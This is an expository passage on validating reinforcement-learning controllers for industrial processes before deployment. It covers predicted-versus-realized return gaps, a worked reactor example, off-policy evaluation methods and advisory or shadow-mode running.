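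They also tested policies on two real devices, a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator solved the simulated tasks but succeeded in only two trials with the plate and none with the cart. Most policies trained with randomization succeeded. The single-simulator policies had already proved more sensitive to changes in parameters such as friction and delay, so a perturbation test would have given a warning, although such a test can't reveal the effect of a side reaction that has no parameter in the simulator.

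### The gap between predicted and realized return

A more direct diagnostic follows the policy through training. After $n$ updates, the gap is

$$G_n = \hat J(\pi_n) - J(\pi_n)$$

where $\hat J$ is the return in the training model and $J$ the return on the plant. Before deployment, the engineer has to estimate $J$ with a model that took no part in training.

Suppose the reactor's training simulator overstates profit by 500 euros per hour in all conditions and predicts temperatures 3 K too low. A second simulator has neither error. Profit rises by 100 euros per hour for each kelvin up to 400 K and falls by 150 euros per hour for each kelvin above that, because the product degrades.

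| Updates | True temperature (K) | Predicted profit (€/h) | Profit in second simulator (€/h) | Gap (€/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 396 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 398 | 2,700 | 2,200 | 500 |
| 200 | 400 | 2,900 | 2,400 | 500 |
| 300 | 402 | 3,100 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 403 | 3,200 | 1,950 | 1,250 |

The constant gap of 500 euros over the first 200 updates is ordinary mismatch. The gap then grows because the policy has begun to exploit the temperature error. The final policy is predicted to earn 700 euros per hour more than the starting one but would actually earn 50 less.

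A growing gap can have a harmless cause. If a simulator overstates every profit by 10%, the gap grows as the policy improves, so the engineer should also check whether the realized return is still rising. A falling return doesn't prove exploitation either. Bakshi and Bose's hopping robot did worse when its planner searched harder, even with the true reward, partly because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead. Exploitation can also occur with a constant gap if it was already present at the first measurement.

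The engineer might now choose the policy from update 200, but that choice would be based partly on the second simulator's results. After hundreds of such choices, the second simulator's errors would also inflate the chosen policy's score, so the final check would need another model.

Published studies have found both large and small gaps between predicted and actual returns. On a simulated pendulum, Pacchiano and colleagues found settings where the policy's return was high in the learned model and close to zero in the true environment. Janner and colleagues found that predicted and actual returns were highly correlated for a hopping robot trained with short rollouts, and that their models tended to underestimate returns. The gap was also small in *Dream-MPC* and in the lutein study, where it was 0.4%.

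*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compared simulated agents with a real robot and found that the agents had learned to slide along walls and take shortcuts through spaces the robot could not enter. The correlation between success in simulation and in reality was 0.18. Changing a few simulator settings raised it to 0.844, but the researchers chose those settings to maximize the correlation, so the higher figure is probably an overestimate.

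An engineer who has no second model or real trials can use disagreement within an ensemble of policies to decide when to stop training. In *Learning Switching Criteria for Sim2Real Transfer of Robotic Fabric Manipulation Policies*, Sharma, Novoseller and colleagues (2022) trained an ensemble by imitation to smooth cloth, and stopped when the policies' disagreement was low or had levelled off. Training stopped after 55 to 60% of its budget, and the real robot spread the cloth to 87 to 94% of its full area. The rule detects when learning has settled, so it could miss an exploit that all the policies share.

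### A high score on the training model

Validation on the training model cannot reveal the gap, because the same model errors still affect the score. Adding new starting states and disturbances only tests whether the policy can handle varied conditions. In the example, the final policy would still earn 3,200 euros in the training simulator, however many episodes the engineer ran.

Matching a simulator to plant data also doesn't guarantee that a policy will perform as well on the plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* describes a simulator of a factory heating network that reproduced total electricity to within 6% and total gas to within 5% over two days. The policy trained in it ran stably on the real network but performed significantly worse than in simulation. Errors at different times can cancel in such totals. Several fitted parameters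 had also ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which was a warning sign.

*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) argues that researchers often confuse the two aims. To solve a simulator, an algorithm may run many copies at once, reset them to any state and keep the best policy it finds. If the simulator stands in for a real system on which the controller will learn, the algorithm should use one copy without such resets, and every reward during learning counts. One example is a controller that learns to dose chemicals at a water treatment plant. Pausing learning to score its policy with exploration turned off would leave out the effects of its experimental doses. In one experiment, an algorithm that learned quickly with 128 parallel simulators was much slower with one.

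They explicitly exclude the usual case in process control, in which a policy trains in a simulator and then moves to the plant. Their argument still matters for fine-tuning on the plant, because published scores may overstate how well an algorithm learns on a single running process.

### Estimating a policy's value from records

Plant records offer a test without a simulator. Importance sampling reweights recorded episodes according to how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions:

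$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right)R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$ and $\pi_b$ is the existing controller, which produced it. If the new policy is twice as likely as $\pi_b$ to take the recorded action at each of ten steps, that episode gets a weight of 1,024, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. If $\pi_b$ always takes one action in a given state and the new policy would never take it, any episode that visits that state gets a weight of zero and provides no information about the new policy.

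Fitted Q-evaluation instead trains a critic on the target $r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$. Because it evaluates one fixed policy, it avoids the maximum over actions that inflates value estimates in ordinary Q-learning, but it still extrapolates wherever the policy's action is missing from the records. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) also describes doubly robust estimation, which combines this kind of critic with importance weights to reduce variance.

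Estimates of a policy's return from recorded data work best when the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the rank correlation between estimated and actual returns was above 0.9 on most tasks for algorithms that stay close to that behaviour. The correlation was quite low on the hardest tasks for an algorithm without that restriction.

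In *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested policy selection on deliberately narrow data, including data from a simulator that imitates industrial equipment such as turbines and chemical reactors. Choosing a policy by its estimated value was hardly better than choosing at random. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) also warns against relying on such estimates alone to choose a policy for production.

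Records can also help correct a simulator. *Physical AI* (2026) describes estimating a simulator's bias from a few paired real and simulated trials, then using that estimate to adjust many simulated trials. Before deployment, the real trials can come only from the existing controller. In the reactor example, if that controller holds 396 K, the paired trials would reveal the constant bias of 500 euros per hour. Subtracting this from the final policy's prediction gives 2,700 euros per hour, which is still 750 too high.

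### Running the policy as an adviser

In advisory running, the policy receives live measurements and proposes actions while the existing controller keeps operating the plant. Engineers can see how the policy handles missing data, delayed readings and faulty sensors, and operators can question strange proposals. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) does this with a recorded production batch. Its controller receives the actual state at each step, and the researchers compare its advice with what the plant did. Because the batch had already run, they can show only the improvement that the model predicts.

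The plant responds only to the actions it receives. If the controller holds the reactor at 396 K while the policy recommends 403 K, a year of running the policy in advisory mode produces thousands of recommendations but no evidence about degradation at 403 K. Advisory mode also never tests how the policy responds to the plant conditions its own actions would create.

On the distillation column, the policy would recommend cutting the reflux whenever purity fell. The existing controller would increase the reflux instead, purity would recover, and the surrogate's predictions would remain perfect. The engineer's only reason to investigate would be that the policy's recommendations constantly differed from the controller's actions.

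Operators learn what the recommended actions do when they follow them, but they will probably reject the riskiest ones. In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, Gassert and Althoff (2024) train an agent alongside a conventional controller and let it take over automatically, but only in states where its estimated return is higher than the controller's. This limits the damage from early mistakes, but an agent that overestimates the value of untried actions could take control in the states where its estimates are most wrong.
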